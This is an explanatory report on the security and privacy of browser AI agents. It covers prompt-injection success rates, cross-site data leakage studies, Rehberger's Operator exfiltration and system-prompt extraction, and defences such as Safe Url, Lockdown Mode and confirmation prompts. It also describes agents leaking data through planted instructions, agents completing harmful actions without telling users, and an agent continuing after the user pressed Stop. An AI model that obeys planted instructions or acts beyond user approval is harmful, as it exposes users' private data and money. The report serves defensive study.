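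Anthropic publishes Gray Swan results too, but on a different set of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. This set builds on a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyzed, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes. Anthropic reports that, within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 2.0 percent of cases against Claude Opus 5, 5.5 percent against Opus 4.8 and 16.5 percent against Meta's Muse Spark, the best-performing model from another company.

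Opus 5's 2.0 percent and Astra's 8.5 percent aren't directly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both sets of results, at 20.0 percent in Anthropic's and 27.0 percent in OpenAI's, so the two tests differ in difficulty or setup. Opus 5 may still be the more resistant model, but these figures can't establish by how much.

### Anthropic's browser tests

Anthropic's browser results are more detailed and also show how much the attack success rate depends on the attacker. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic used an automated attacker that combined many known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Without the browser extension's safeguards, 8.0 percent of the attacks that Opus 4.5 encountered succeeded. The original safeguards lowered this only to 7.6 percent, but improved ones lowered it to 1.4 percent.

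By May 2026, attacks in Anthropic's automated browser test almost never succeeded against Opus 4.8. Anthropic then hired professional red-teamers, people who attack systems to find their weaknesses, to search for new attacks in more complicated web environments. Their attacks succeeded against the same model in 31.5 percent of attempts. The rate was higher because the automated test had almost no attacks left that could fool the model, while the red-teamers found new ones.

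A defense that stops every known injection may fail against one designed with it in mind. The developer has to choose a defense first, and an attacker can then study it, vary the attack and keep whatever works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) addresses this problem, and Anthropic cites it as a warning against relying on fixed collections of attacks.

The new test has 129 scenarios with ten attempts in each. A program checks whether the agent carried out the harmful action. The table shows the share of attempts and the share of scenarios in which it did. The models had extended reasoning switched on.

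| Model and protection | Attempts, model alone | Scenarios, model alone | Attempts, protected | Scenarios, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, May safeguards | 31.5% | 62.8% | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Opus 4.8, auto mode | 31.5% | 62.8% | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| Opus 5, auto mode | 3.7% | 8.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0.93% | 7.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mythos 5, auto mode | 29.7% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

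The often-quoted fall in the attack success rate for Opus 4.8, from 31.5 to 0.5 percent, is measured per attempt. Measured per scenario, the rate fell from 62.8 to 3.9 percent, so an attacker with ten tries still got through in about one scenario in 26. Claude Cowork, where Anthropic ran the July tests, always has at least the probes switched on, so no Cowork user gets the model alone. But users who don't choose auto mode have less protection than the zero success rates in that mode suggest.

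More capable models aren't necessarily more resistant to prompt injection. Mythos 5 was nearly as easy to fool as Opus 4.8 without safeguards, while Sonnet 5, a smaller model, did better than both and Opus 5. Extra reasoning doesn't reliably help either. Attackers succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 31.5 percent of attempts with reasoning on and 17.8 percent with it off.

Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a good result, but it doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. They weren't a random sample, because the red-teamers developed their attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7. Anthropic warned in May that attacks transferred in this way might miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8. The scores for Opus 4.8 without safeguards are the same in May and July,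 so Anthropic probably used the same attacks on Opus 5, which is two versions newer than the model they were made for.

### From one attempt to many

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 percent, that chance is 9.6 percent over ten attempts and 63 percent over 100.

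This formula can be checked against published results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.5 at one, ten and 100 attempts, and the rest of the table comes from Anthropic's cards.

| Test | Success per attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
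| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 10 | 98% | 62.8% |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 7.14% | 200 | over 99.9% | 50.0% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |

The formula's estimate is too high every time, and by a wide margin over many attempts, because successes cluster. In the last row, Anthropic's attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, 2,800 in all, and about 15 succeeded, all in a single scenario. Using the average rate treats the agent as slightly vulnerable in all 14 scenarios, when it was fairly easy to fool in one and resisted every attempt in the other 13.

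The calculation can also underestimate the risk, because it assumes that later attempts are no more likely to succeed than earlier ones. An attacker who learns from failed attempts would succeed more often than a rate measured with fixed attacks suggests.

Safeguards can also make each attempt less likely to succeed without stopping a persistent attacker. In Anthropic's computer-use test, they lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 7.14 to 5.11 percent of attempts. Over 200 attempts, however, the attacker succeeded in seven of the 14 scenarios without safeguards and eight with them, a difference Anthropic attributes to chance. But in the browser, Anthropic's safeguards cut both the success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded by more than 90 percent.

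The success of prompt injection can depend as much on the setting as on the model. VentureBeat reports that in a restricted coding environment, no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards. On a graphical interface, where the model works with screens and buttons, the success rate without safeguards was 17.8 percent for a single attempt and 78.6 percent over 200 attempts. With safeguards, the rate over 200 attempts was 57.1 percent. A general figure for a model is therefore of little use in judging the risk of a browser agent.

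When an attacker plants an instruction on a public page, the number of agents that read it matters more than the number of attempts against each agent. If a million agents read the same comment and on average 0.5 percent obey it, the attacker can expect 5,000 successes. That expected number is the same even if the successes are not independent, and in practice they would cluster among users of the same model and settings.

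Anthropic considers its tests harsher than real conditions. Its test attackers optimize directly against the scenarios and get many tries, whereas a real attacker doesn't know the target's setup and risks detection with repeated attempts. This argument is convincing for a company's private system but weaker for a consumer product, since an attacker can install the same extension on their own computer and practice there without attacking anyone.

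### Attacks in actual use

Testers arrange for the agent to read an injection, so these rates measure how often the attack succeeds after that, not how likely a user's agent is to encounter one. Someone whose agent encounters one a day faces a much higher risk than someone whose agent encounters one a year, even if both use the same model.

OpenAI writes that it looks for active attacks across its services and adds the techniques it sees outside attackers use to its own tests. It doesn't describe a specific case or say how many attempts or victims there have been. The resignation email and Zenity's takeovers were demonstrations by people testing the products. They are good evidence that products on the market could fail in these ways, but they can't be used to estimate how many users have lost money or data.

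### Whether it can be solved

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams and social engineering, which people have never eliminated either. The company aims to make attacks harder and more expensive, so that users can eventually trust the agent as they would a security-aware colleague. Seven months later, The Decoder covered the results for Opus 5 under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

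Newer models resist prompt injection measurably better. On Anthropic's browser test, the share of attempts that succeeded without safeguards fell from 31.5 percent with Opus 4.8 to 3.7 percent with Opus 5, within about two months and with what seem to be the same attacks. On Gray Swan's tests, the newest attack success rates for both companies are about a third of the previous ones. An attacker who copies a known injection is now unlikely to succeed against these models.

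But a newer model can be less resistant to prompt injection than its predecessor. On the browser test without safeguards, 5.9 percent of attempts succeeded against Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, compared with 29.7 percent against Mythos 5, according to Anthropic. Resistance also dropped between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. A user whose product switches models can therefore lose some protection without noticing.

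The test also doesn't fully support The Decoder's headline. OpenAI's claim is about attackers who keep adapting, while the zero for Opus 5 comes from attacks that people developed against an older model. To support the headline, skilled attackers would have to target the current model with its safeguards on, and keep failing. Anthropic came closer to such a test with Opus 4.8, when it and Gray Swan ran a one-week contest with prizes for successful injections, but the Claude models in it had no additional safeguards. When Anthropic published the Opus 5 card, it was still setting up the equivalent contest for that model.

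## What private data an agent can read and leak

A browser agent in a signed-in session can read far more private data than most errands need. While ordering headphones, it may see the user's home address, the last digits of a card and a page of past orders. The agent's provider receives some of this data in normal use, because pages must be sent to its model before the agent can act on them. The agent may also misjudge what to share with a website, for example by giving the shop the user's date of birth when the form marks it as optional. An attacker may also extract data, for instance by planting an instruction that leads the agent to send the user's address to a stranger.

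These three kinds of exposure need different remedies. An agent that never obeyed a planted instruction could still fill in more form fields than necessary, and its provider would still receive the pages it read.

### What the provider keeps

When its agent works in Chrome, OpenAI stores the browser activity that becomes part of the agent's context, such as page text, screenshots, tool calls and summaries, but not a separate, complete record of what the agent does. The stored activity can include a lot of material the user never asked about. If the agent opens six emails to find one invoice, the text of the other five may stay in the conversation.

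The same applies to browsing history, if the user lets the agent search it. OpenAI warns that the history can contain search terms, internal company addresses and activity from the user's other devices, and that a misleading page could cause the agent to copy these somewhere unintended.

OpenAI does not store passwords that users type into the cloud browser's secure sign-in form. The user's general ChatGPT data settings cover information from websites, and the cloud browser's help page gives no retention period for screenshots. For the cloud browser's predecessor, which OpenAI has since closed, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* states that chats, browsing history and screenshots were kept until the user deleted them, and that OpenAI then removed them from its systems within 90 days. Authorized staff and contractors could view them to investigate abuse, give support or handle legal matters, and also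 to improve the models unless the user had opted out.

OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* gives a shorter period of 30 days for files in deleted projects and custom versions of ChatGPT, with exceptions for security and legal obligations. Neither period necessarily applies to screenshots from the cloud browser.

Clearing cookies signs the agent out of a website but doesn't remove the text it has already read there. That text stays in the conversation, which the user has to delete separately.

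Memories can carry information from one task to another. OpenAI's Atlas browser had an optional feature that summarized the pages a user visited. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* describes filters meant to keep out bank account numbers, passwords, addresses and medical records. OpenAI deleted the page content right after summarizing it and deleted the summaries within seven days, but it first used the summaries to update longer-lasting memories, such as that the user was planning a trip to Big Sur.

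Atlas has closed, but OpenAI now offers Computer History, a Mac feature that helps ChatGPT recall earlier work in desktop apps as well as websites. According to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, it is off by default, requires the memory feature and covers the apps and sites the user chooses to include. *Dear diary*, an article by the security company Kaspersky, explains that Computer History reads the text on the screen and records clicks, typing and switches between apps. Chronicle, an earlier OpenAI feature, took screenshots instead. OpenAI's *Chronicle* states that the company processed these on its servers but did not keep them there afterwards unless the law required it. The resulting memories stayed on the user's computer, where other programs could read them.

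### Disclosure without an attacker

Suppose the headphones shop offers to register the warranty and asks for a name, email address, phone number and date of birth, but requires only the first two. The agent may have all four from the user's account page. If it fills in everything, the registration succeeds and a benchmark would count the task as complete, although the shop now has two details it didn't need.

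Some disclosure is useful. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of a link to a car search service that includes the user's home city, London, which helps the user find a nearby car. If the agent also included the user's salary, the service might learn how much the user could pay, and the user would probably object.

To measure unnecessary disclosure, a tester has to decide which details each task requires, then check everything the agent sent, even when the task succeeded. OpenAI's simulated workplace test covers part of this by counting cases where private data goes to someone who should not have it. But it would probably not count a phone number entered in an optional field on a shop's form, because the shop is allowed to ask for it. Its data exfiltration rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents enter more details in forms than the task requires.

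An agent that keeps working has more opportunities for such mistakes, as when OpenAI's dots carried information from one job into an unrelated one.

### A bank and a blog in two tabs

If a user has a bank's website open in one tab and a blog in another, the browser's same-origin policy stops the blog's code from reading the account balance, changing the bank's page or taking its cookies, because the two sites have different origins. The policy also applies if the blog embeds the bank's page in an iframe, a window inside one page that displays another. Without it, any website a person visited could try to read their accounts on other sites.

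A user with their bank account open in one tab and a blog in another might ask an agent whether they can afford a course the blog recommends. The agent reads the balance in one tab and the price in the other, so both are in its context window. If someone has planted an instruction in the blog's comments, the agent may follow it and type the balance into the comment form.

Neither step breaks the same-origin policy. The browser treats the agent as the user, who is allowed to read the bank's page and to write a comment on the blog. The balance passes from one site to the other through the model, where the policy doesn't apply. The agent can also leak the balance without an attacker, for instance by mentioning it when it asks the course's seller about payment plans.

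### The University of Washington study

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, University of Washington researchers Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested which of seven browser assistants could carry data across this boundary. They ran the tests in late January and early February 2026.

The researchers built pages on two domains, each with a different fact about a fictional person called Alice. In one test, the main page stated that she likes cats, and an embedded page from the other domain stated that she likes horses. If an assistant answered that Alice likes both, it had read both pages. The researchers recorded an ability if it appeared in at least one attempt. When an assistant didn't do what they asked, they tried at least three more times in new chats.

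| Assistant | Reads embedded pages from another site | Reads another site's tab | Reads masked passwords | Types into a page when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | No | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes, if logged in | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | Yes, in Auto Browse |
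| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords |

A "no" in the table can mean that the software prevents something or that the model declined to do it. In Firefox, the restriction was clearly in the software. The assistant received information about a page only when the user pressed a summary button, which sent the main page's text without any embedded pages. A model's refusal is less dependable because a different prompt might overcome it.

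Copilot was the only assistant that freely read tabs from different sites, but it did not seem to detect embedded pages. It also could not type into a page, so an attacker could not have used it to fill in a form with stolen data.

#### The theft on Atlas

Roesner and Kohlbrenner got ChatGPT Atlas, in Agent Mode, to leak data from one website to another. Their test page contained a simplified prompt injection and an embedded page from another domain. Atlas summarized both pages and typed the summary into a text box on the main page, which automatically submitted it to a server standing in for the attacker's. The attack also let an embedded page steal data from the page around it.

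The second version is the more plausible threat. An attacker can steal from an embedded bank page only if the bank lets other sites embed it and accepts its cookies there, which modern websites and browsers generally restrict. But a page with private data may display an advertisement in an iframe, and a malicious advertisement could use the agent to read the page around it.

Chrome with Gemini (in its Auto Browse mode), Claude for Chrome and Comet also met the preconditions for this attack, because all three could read an embedded page from another site and type into a page. The researchers tried a simple injection, which failed on all three, and did not try to develop a better one. They concluded that in these products, the protection normally provided by the same-origin policy was only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

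The same access would let an attacker forge actions on another site, such as submitting a form. Claude for Chrome was the only assistant that could insert and run its own code in a page. In one demonstration, an embedded page got Claude to change the text of the page around it, but only after the researchers confirmed that Claude should follow the instructions.

#### Passwords and memories

The researchers typed a word into a password field, where the browser displayed it as dots, and asked each assistant what the field contained. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome both answered correctly. The dots hide a password on the screen, but the characters remain in the page's underlying structure. Claude said it read them there, though a model's account of its own methods isn't always reliable.

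Chat memory also carried information between sites. Near the end of the tests, Comet listed seven animals that Alice liked, drawn from earlier conversations and pages. An agent may therefore still be able to use what it read on a bank's page after the tab is closed.

False information can also spread through an agent's memory. An agent might correctly identify a fake bank website as a phishing page, but weeks later give the user the phone number it found there. This attack doesn't require a prompt injection. The researchers did not carry out the full attack, but it is plausible because Atlas had trouble tracking which information came from which tab.

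#### The companies' responses

The researchers gave all the companies more than 60 days' notice before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged the findings and sent responses that the researchers called thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include an end-to-end prompt injection attack. Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied when the paper came out.

OpenAI was right that the attack was incomplete, but the researchers' main question was what an attacker could reach after a successful injection. Other researchers had already shown that injections could succeed against Atlas.

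#### Findings that may be out of date

The study's only full demonstration of data theft and one of its two findings about masked passwords concern Atlas, which has since been discontinued.

The study did not cover ChatGPT's newer Chrome extension. Its permissions are broad enough to raise the same concerns, but they don't show what the software passes to the model or whether the model would reveal a password.

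The other products have changed too. Gemini gained the ability to type into pages during the study. The researchers tested Claude in a setting that let it act without asking permission each time, and Anthropic has since released models that resist prompt injection better. The findings about what the products could read may stay accurate longer than those about what the models refused to do, because a company can replace a model without redesigning the software around it.

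The paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now. On the study's website, Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise caution and single out Claude for Chrome as especially risky. They rate Brave, Edge and Firefox as more limited but more secure. Microsoft, which makes Edge, helped fund the research through gifts.

### Willison's three conditions

Software developer Simon Willison (2024) described how link previews in chat services such as Slack can leak private data. These services automatically fetch a preview of any link someone posts. If a chatbot there can read private data and is vulnerable to prompt injection, an attacker can get it to post a link to the attacker's server with the data in the URL. The service sends the data to that server when it fetches the preview, even if nobody clicks the link.

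The attack depends on three conditions:

- the agent has access to private data
- it reads untrusted content
- it has a way to send data out.

An attacker can steal private data through an agent only if the agent can access that data, reads untrusted content that can contain the attacker's instructions, and can send the data out.

In February 2025, the researcher Johann Rehberger showed that OpenAI's Operator could meet all three conditions. Text in a GitHub issue led Operator to copy a private email address from a signed-in Hacker News account into a text box that transmitted its contents without a submit button (Willison, 2025). This bypassed Operator's usual request for confirmation.

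Browser agents often have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, even without any unusual setup. A mailbox contains private messages, and anyone who knows the address can send untrusted ones. The agent can send data out by writing an email, filling in a form or opening a web address.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses a similar two-part analysis. A source gives the attacker a way to influence the agent, and a sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances, such as sending information to a third party. Its example is an email that outside researchers wrote in 2025, which looked like a routine message about staff changes but directed the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to an outside system. The attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails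 about a new employee process. Telling the agent to ignore unrelated mail might not have helped, because the email containing the instructions was also part of an ordinary task.

A browser agent has to read untrusted content to be useful on the open web, so the defenses below limit either its access to private data or its ways of sending data out. They don't address what a provider stores, and they offer less protection against an agent that gives a legitimate website too much information.

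### Signed-out browsing

An agent that browses signed out sees the public version of a website. On a shopping site, it can compare headphones but can't see the user's orders, saved address or card, so an attacker can't use it to get them from the site.

Atlas had a signed-out option for Agent Mode. In the Roesner and Kohlbrenner study, the agent saw personalized pages and what the user had typed only in the logged-in setting. Signing out protects this data even if the model fails to recognize an attack, because the browser never gives the data to the model. It doesn't protect private information from other sources, such as the user's request, uploaded files and saved memories.

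Many tasks require an account, so providers have reasons to let agents sign in, as OpenAI did when it added sign-in to its cloud browser. Users can still keep that browser signed out by declining login requests, or sign it out again by clearing its cookies. They can also clear cookies and browsing history in the built-in browser of OpenAI's desktop app. Anthropic's built-in browser starts without the user's logins if they decline to import cookies. Anthropic says this browser has the same browsing capabilities as Claude in Chrome, so starting without logins limits which accounts Claude can reach but not what it can do on a page.

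Willison recommended starting a fresh session for each Operator task. For a purchase, he suggested providing payment details only at checkout and wiping the session right after. This limits how much an attacker can reach at any one time, but the user has to remember to do it. Willison was uneasy that Operator kept cookies between sessions by default, because people easily forget to clear them.

### Safe Url

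When a browser opens a web address, it sends the address to the website, which commonly records it. An address can contain extra text after the site's name, so an attacker can try to get an agent to put private data there. The data can then leak without the agent writing a message or filling in a form. Even loading an image can send it, and the user may not notice.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes Safe Url, a check against this kind of theft. OpenAI keeps an index of public web addresses, built by scanning the web without access to users' conversations or accounts. Before an agent automatically opens an address, the software looks for an exact match in the index. If it finds one, the agent can open the address, because an address that was already public is unlikely to contain data from the user's conversation. If there is no match, the software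 either has the agent try a different website or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

OpenAI considered allowing only well-known websites, but many of them have links that redirect visitors elsewhere, and an attacker could use these to send data through a trusted site to an untrusted one. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings, which people might learn to click through without reading. Checking whether the exact address is in a public index avoids some of these problems, but it works better for public articles than for pages in signed-in accounts, which the index can't normally include. Some public sites also ask OpenAI not to index them, and OpenAI asks users to confirm every link to those sites.

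OpenAI describes Safe Url as a second barrier. In most of the attacks OpenAI knows of, the model refuses to send the data. If the model is fooled and Safe Url detects that information from the conversation would reach a third party, it either shows the user that information and asks for approval, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. Showing the data should help more than a general warning, because users can recognize their own address in a link.

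OpenAI guarantees only that, with Safe Url, the agent won't quietly leak user data through the web address itself. That guarantee doesn't cover text boxes, through which data leaked in the Operator and Atlas demonstrations. OpenAI's March 2026 description of Safe Url lists Atlas and its Deep Research feature among the products that use it, but the description predates the Chrome extension.

### Lockdown Mode

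Lockdown Mode restricts ChatGPT's connections to the outside world. OpenAI launched it for organizations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. In *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI recommends it for a small group of users who face advanced threats, such as executives and security teams, and says most people don't need it.

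With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, so its browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. An instruction in a stored page or an uploaded file may still fool the model, but the model can't send private data to an attacker by opening the attacker's website. Software enforces these limits, so they don't depend on the model's judgement.

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists the features it restricts:

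- live web browsing
- images from the web and in ordinary responses
- Deep Research and agent mode
- network access for code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace
- file downloads for data analysis.

In Lockdown Mode, users can still upload files, generate images, share conversations and use memory. The mode also leaves the model training setting unchanged, so it does little to limit the data OpenAI itself receives.

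Data can still leak through connected apps. For personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services, and changes made through apps, when either would conflict with its protections. In managed workspaces, administrators choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises them to enable actions that change something in an app only if they are sure an attacker can't see the result. For example, an agent could leak data by writing it into a document that an outsider can open.

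Users can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat when they need a live website, but this removes the protection for that task. The larger gap for browser agents is that Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, the software behind OpenAI's original Chrome extension. The list of restricted features includes agent mode, which OpenAI has closed, but not the cloud browser or the Chrome extension. Lockdown Mode may therefore not restrict an agent working in a user's own Chrome browser.

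## Asking before acting: confirmations and permission settings

Most people don't restrict their browser agent as tightly as Lockdown Mode does. Their main protection against a wrong purchase or a misdirected email is the confirmation, in which the agent pauses and asks the user to approve a specific action, such as placing a $97 order for headphones.

Approving a website lets the agent work there but doesn't settle which actions it may take. In ChatGPT's cloud browser, users still confirm each booking and payment on sites they have approved, according to Notebookcheck.

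Watch mode pauses the agent on sensitive sites when the user stops watching. The software can detect that the user has left the page, but not whether a user still on the page is paying attention. Operator used watch mode for email. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor, kept it on for the rest of a task once the agent had used its visual browser in a sensitive setting, such as a signed-in bank account.

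In a takeover, the user does a step themselves, usually typing a password, entering card details or solving a CAPTCHA. Unlike a confirmation, a takeover can keep a secret from the model. In a refusal, the agent declines the task even if the user would have approved every step, as OpenAI required Operator to do for stock trading.

### Where to put the question

In January 2025, Johann Rehberger extracted the standing instructions OpenAI had given Operator. Willison (2025) quotes the passage on confirmations in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*. OpenAI told the agent to ask before the final step of any task with "external side effects", such as submitting a purchase, deleting or editing data, making an appointment or sending a message. It told the agent not to ask before adding items to a cart or taking other intermediate steps.

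If the agent waits until the checkout page to ask, it knows the model, the delivery address and the total, so the user can judge the actual order before there is anything to undo. The headphones buyer also gets one question instead of a dozen. But if the agent chose an unwanted wired pair early on, the user finds out only at the end, and the work done after that choice is wasted. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) treats this as a scheduling problem and compares a single check at the end with intermediate checks timed to keep the whole task as short as possible.

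The rule also assumes that the agent can recognize the final step and that nothing important happens before it. Neither is always true.

A free trial might charge $15 a month from day 31 unless the user cancels. An agent that treats it as a free registration may not ask before signing up. If the agent only asks "Shall I start the free trial?", it asks at the right time but doesn't mention the charge. Google avoids this problem by having the user complete the sign-up. Its *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists creating an account and accepting terms of service among the steps that the agent may hand over, which would cover most trials.

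A draft saved in a private mailbox is harmless, but colleagues can read a shared document as the agent types, so they could see a salary figure before the agent presses any button. OpenAI's rule mentions editing data, but asking before every edit would make the agent useless for writing. It would be more practical to ask once, before the first edit in a place other people can see.

Some forms send each field to the server as soon as the agent fills it in, as the text box did in Rehberger's attack on Operator. The site then has the data before the agent would ask for confirmation.

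The shared draft and the self-submitting form both cause harm before the final step. A better rule would be to ask before the first step the user can't undo. Claude in Chrome partly follows this rule, because it asks before entering potentially sensitive information into a page, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. But the agent still has to identify which step can't be undone, and a web page rarely shows whether a text box transmits what someone types.

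*Building the Web for Agents* (2025) argues that website maintainers should have a central part in designing approvals, since a bank and a news site need different ones, and agent makers can only guess what each site needs. An honest bank would probably do this well, but a shop that profits when customers forget to cancel trials has little reason to flag those trials for approval.

Harm can also build up over several steps that each look fine. An agent might share a folder with a client on Monday and file a confidential price list in it on Tuesday. A confirmation that mentions only the filing doesn't show that the client can open the list. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links the pending action to the earlier ones and states their combined effect.

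### How often the agents asked

OpenAI tested whether Operator asked for confirmation when it should on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. On average, it asked in 92 percent of the cases where it should have. In a separate, artificially generated set, it refused 94 percent of high-risk tasks.

An average over 20 categories can hide a weak one. If OpenAI spread the tasks evenly, each category had only about 30, too few to reliably tell 85 percent from 95 percent.

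OpenAI repeated the comparison for ChatGPT agent in July 2025.

| Test | Operator on GPT-4o | Operator on o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before a relevant action | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks | 92% | 98% | 89% |

OpenAI calls the 91.0 percent an underestimate, because the test wrongly counted many runs as failures. It reports higher recall for the actions it considered critical, with 100.0 percent for financial transactions and for changes to permissions, such as who can open a document, and 99.9 percent for high-stakes messages. It doesn't give the number of test cases, so it is hard to judge how reliable the 100.0 percent figures are. ChatGPT agent was also less likely than the o3 version of Operator to refuse a high-stakes financial task such as an account transfer, though some of those transfers would still have triggered a confirmation.

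Recall does not count unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100 percent but be too tedious to use. Neither of OpenAI's documents reports how often the agent interrupted its user unnecessarily.

These tests also concern actions that are risky by type, such as sending an email. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents on actions that look routine unless the agent considers a fact on another page. When the task took the agent through that page, a DeepSeek model loaded the page every time before deciding, but still completed the harmful action in 39 to 87 percent of runs, depending on where the fact appeared. Agents that went ahead rarely told the user about the problem. When the fact was in an email that the agent didn't need for the task, agents almost never opened the email. A confirmation would have helped in these cases only if it had included the fact, because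 a user who sees only the routine action would probably approve it.

### What recall is worth if users don't look

Operator made five serious errors in 100 test prompts before OpenAI added safeguards. If a share *r* of such errors triggers a confirmation, and the user catches a share *c* of the errors in those confirmations, the number left per 100 tasks is

5 × (1 − *r* × *c*).

With 92 percent recall and a user who catches every error the agent asks about, 0.4 serious errors remain, all from actions the agent never asked about. If the user catches half, 2.7 remain. Raising recall to 100 percent would then lower the number only to 2.5, whereas getting the user to catch three errors in four would lower it to about 1.6.

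OpenAI estimates that its safeguards, mainly confirmations, cut the risk from mistakes by about 90 percent. By the same formula, users would have to catch about 98 percent of the errors they are asked about for confirmations alone to achieve that at 92 percent recall. OpenAI doesn't describe measuring how many errors real users catch.

The calculation assumes that the agent is as likely to ask about a mistaken action as about a correct one, and that the confirmation reveals the mistake. One of Operator's five errors was a medication reminder set for the wrong date. A user could not catch that error from a confirmation that asked "Create this reminder?" without showing the date.

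### Permission modes in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

A permission mode is a setting that determines which actions need approval and who or what gives it. The table compares the main modes in three Chrome-based products, as their makers described them between June and August 2026.

| Product and mode | What the user approves | How long an approval lasts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's extension, default | Each new website; each request for browsing history | A website: the current chat, or until the user removes it from a list. History: one request |
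| ChatGPT's extension, "always allow browser content" | No websites | Until the user changes the setting |
| Claude in Chrome, manual | Each action, or all actions on a website | One action, or until the user revokes it |
| Claude in Chrome, automatic | Sensitive steps and whatever the automatic check refers back | Usually one action |
| Gemini in Chrome, auto browse | The plan, then steps such as messages, web forms and changes to data | One task or step; sign-in with a saved password, until the user removes it |

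OpenAI's default prompts are mainly about which websites the agent may use, and a user who turns on "always allow browser content" stops getting them. Users can't permanently approve access to their browsing history. A separate confirmation policy in the agent's instructions determines whether it asks before placing an order, such as for headphones.

For apps the user has connected to ChatGPT, the prompts are for approving actions. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes approval cards that can offer a middle option to allow the current action and future low-risk ones on the same account. The cloud browser has a middle option for websites, in which ChatGPT checks each address and stops only if something looks unsafe.

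Anthropic's manual mode works differently in the two versions of Claude's side panel. In the older version, Claude lists the websites it wants to use and its planned approach, and the user approves this plan or asks for changes. In the newer version, which runs as a Claude Cowork session, Claude asks before each action without first presenting a plan.

In automatic mode, a safety check reviews each action in place of the user. If the check blocks something, Claude looks for a safer approach or asks the user, and after repeated blocks it goes back to asking about every step. A third mode, "Skip all approvals", removes the check as well. Anthropic's guide is inconsistent about this mode. It says Claude doesn't pause to ask, but elsewhere it requires explicit permission in every mode before Claude enters sensitive information, grants authorizations or changes permission settings.

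Claude in Chrome does not take certain actions even with the user's approval, including making purchases, creating accounts, permanently deleting data and handling card details. A user who wants to buy headphones therefore has to place the order themselves, whatever their permission settings.

Before Google's Gemini starts a task, the user reviews its plan and presses "Start Task". Gemini is then meant to ask before it sends messages, submits web forms, changes data or schedules events, and it may leave the final step of a payment to the user, but this behavior is not guaranteed. The technology site 9to5Google reports that Chrome checks for sensitive websites by comparing the address with a fixed list, which makes that check more dependable.

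If a user presses Stop in Chrome while Gemini Spark, Google's longer-running agent, is browsing, Spark may continue the task in a remote browser. To cancel the whole task, the user has to stop it in Spark itself.

Permission settings don't always do what their names suggest. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot, when set to "Needs approval", still created an email draft without asking, and the browser's technical log recorded that no approval was required. They found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode, and the agent opened Gmail there freely. They concluded that companies tend to offer either constant prompts or an automatic reviewer that users can hardly inspect or control.

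Automatic review is already the default in the newer side panel, and on 22 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week. Users who never open the settings will then be asked for confirmation far less often.

### Whether people read what they approve

The published approval rates come from coding agents, which write and run programs on a developer's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 percent of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article gave 93 percent.

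A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If 97 percent of proposed commands are fine, a careful developer should approve 97 percent of them. Finding out whether people notice bad commands requires showing them some.

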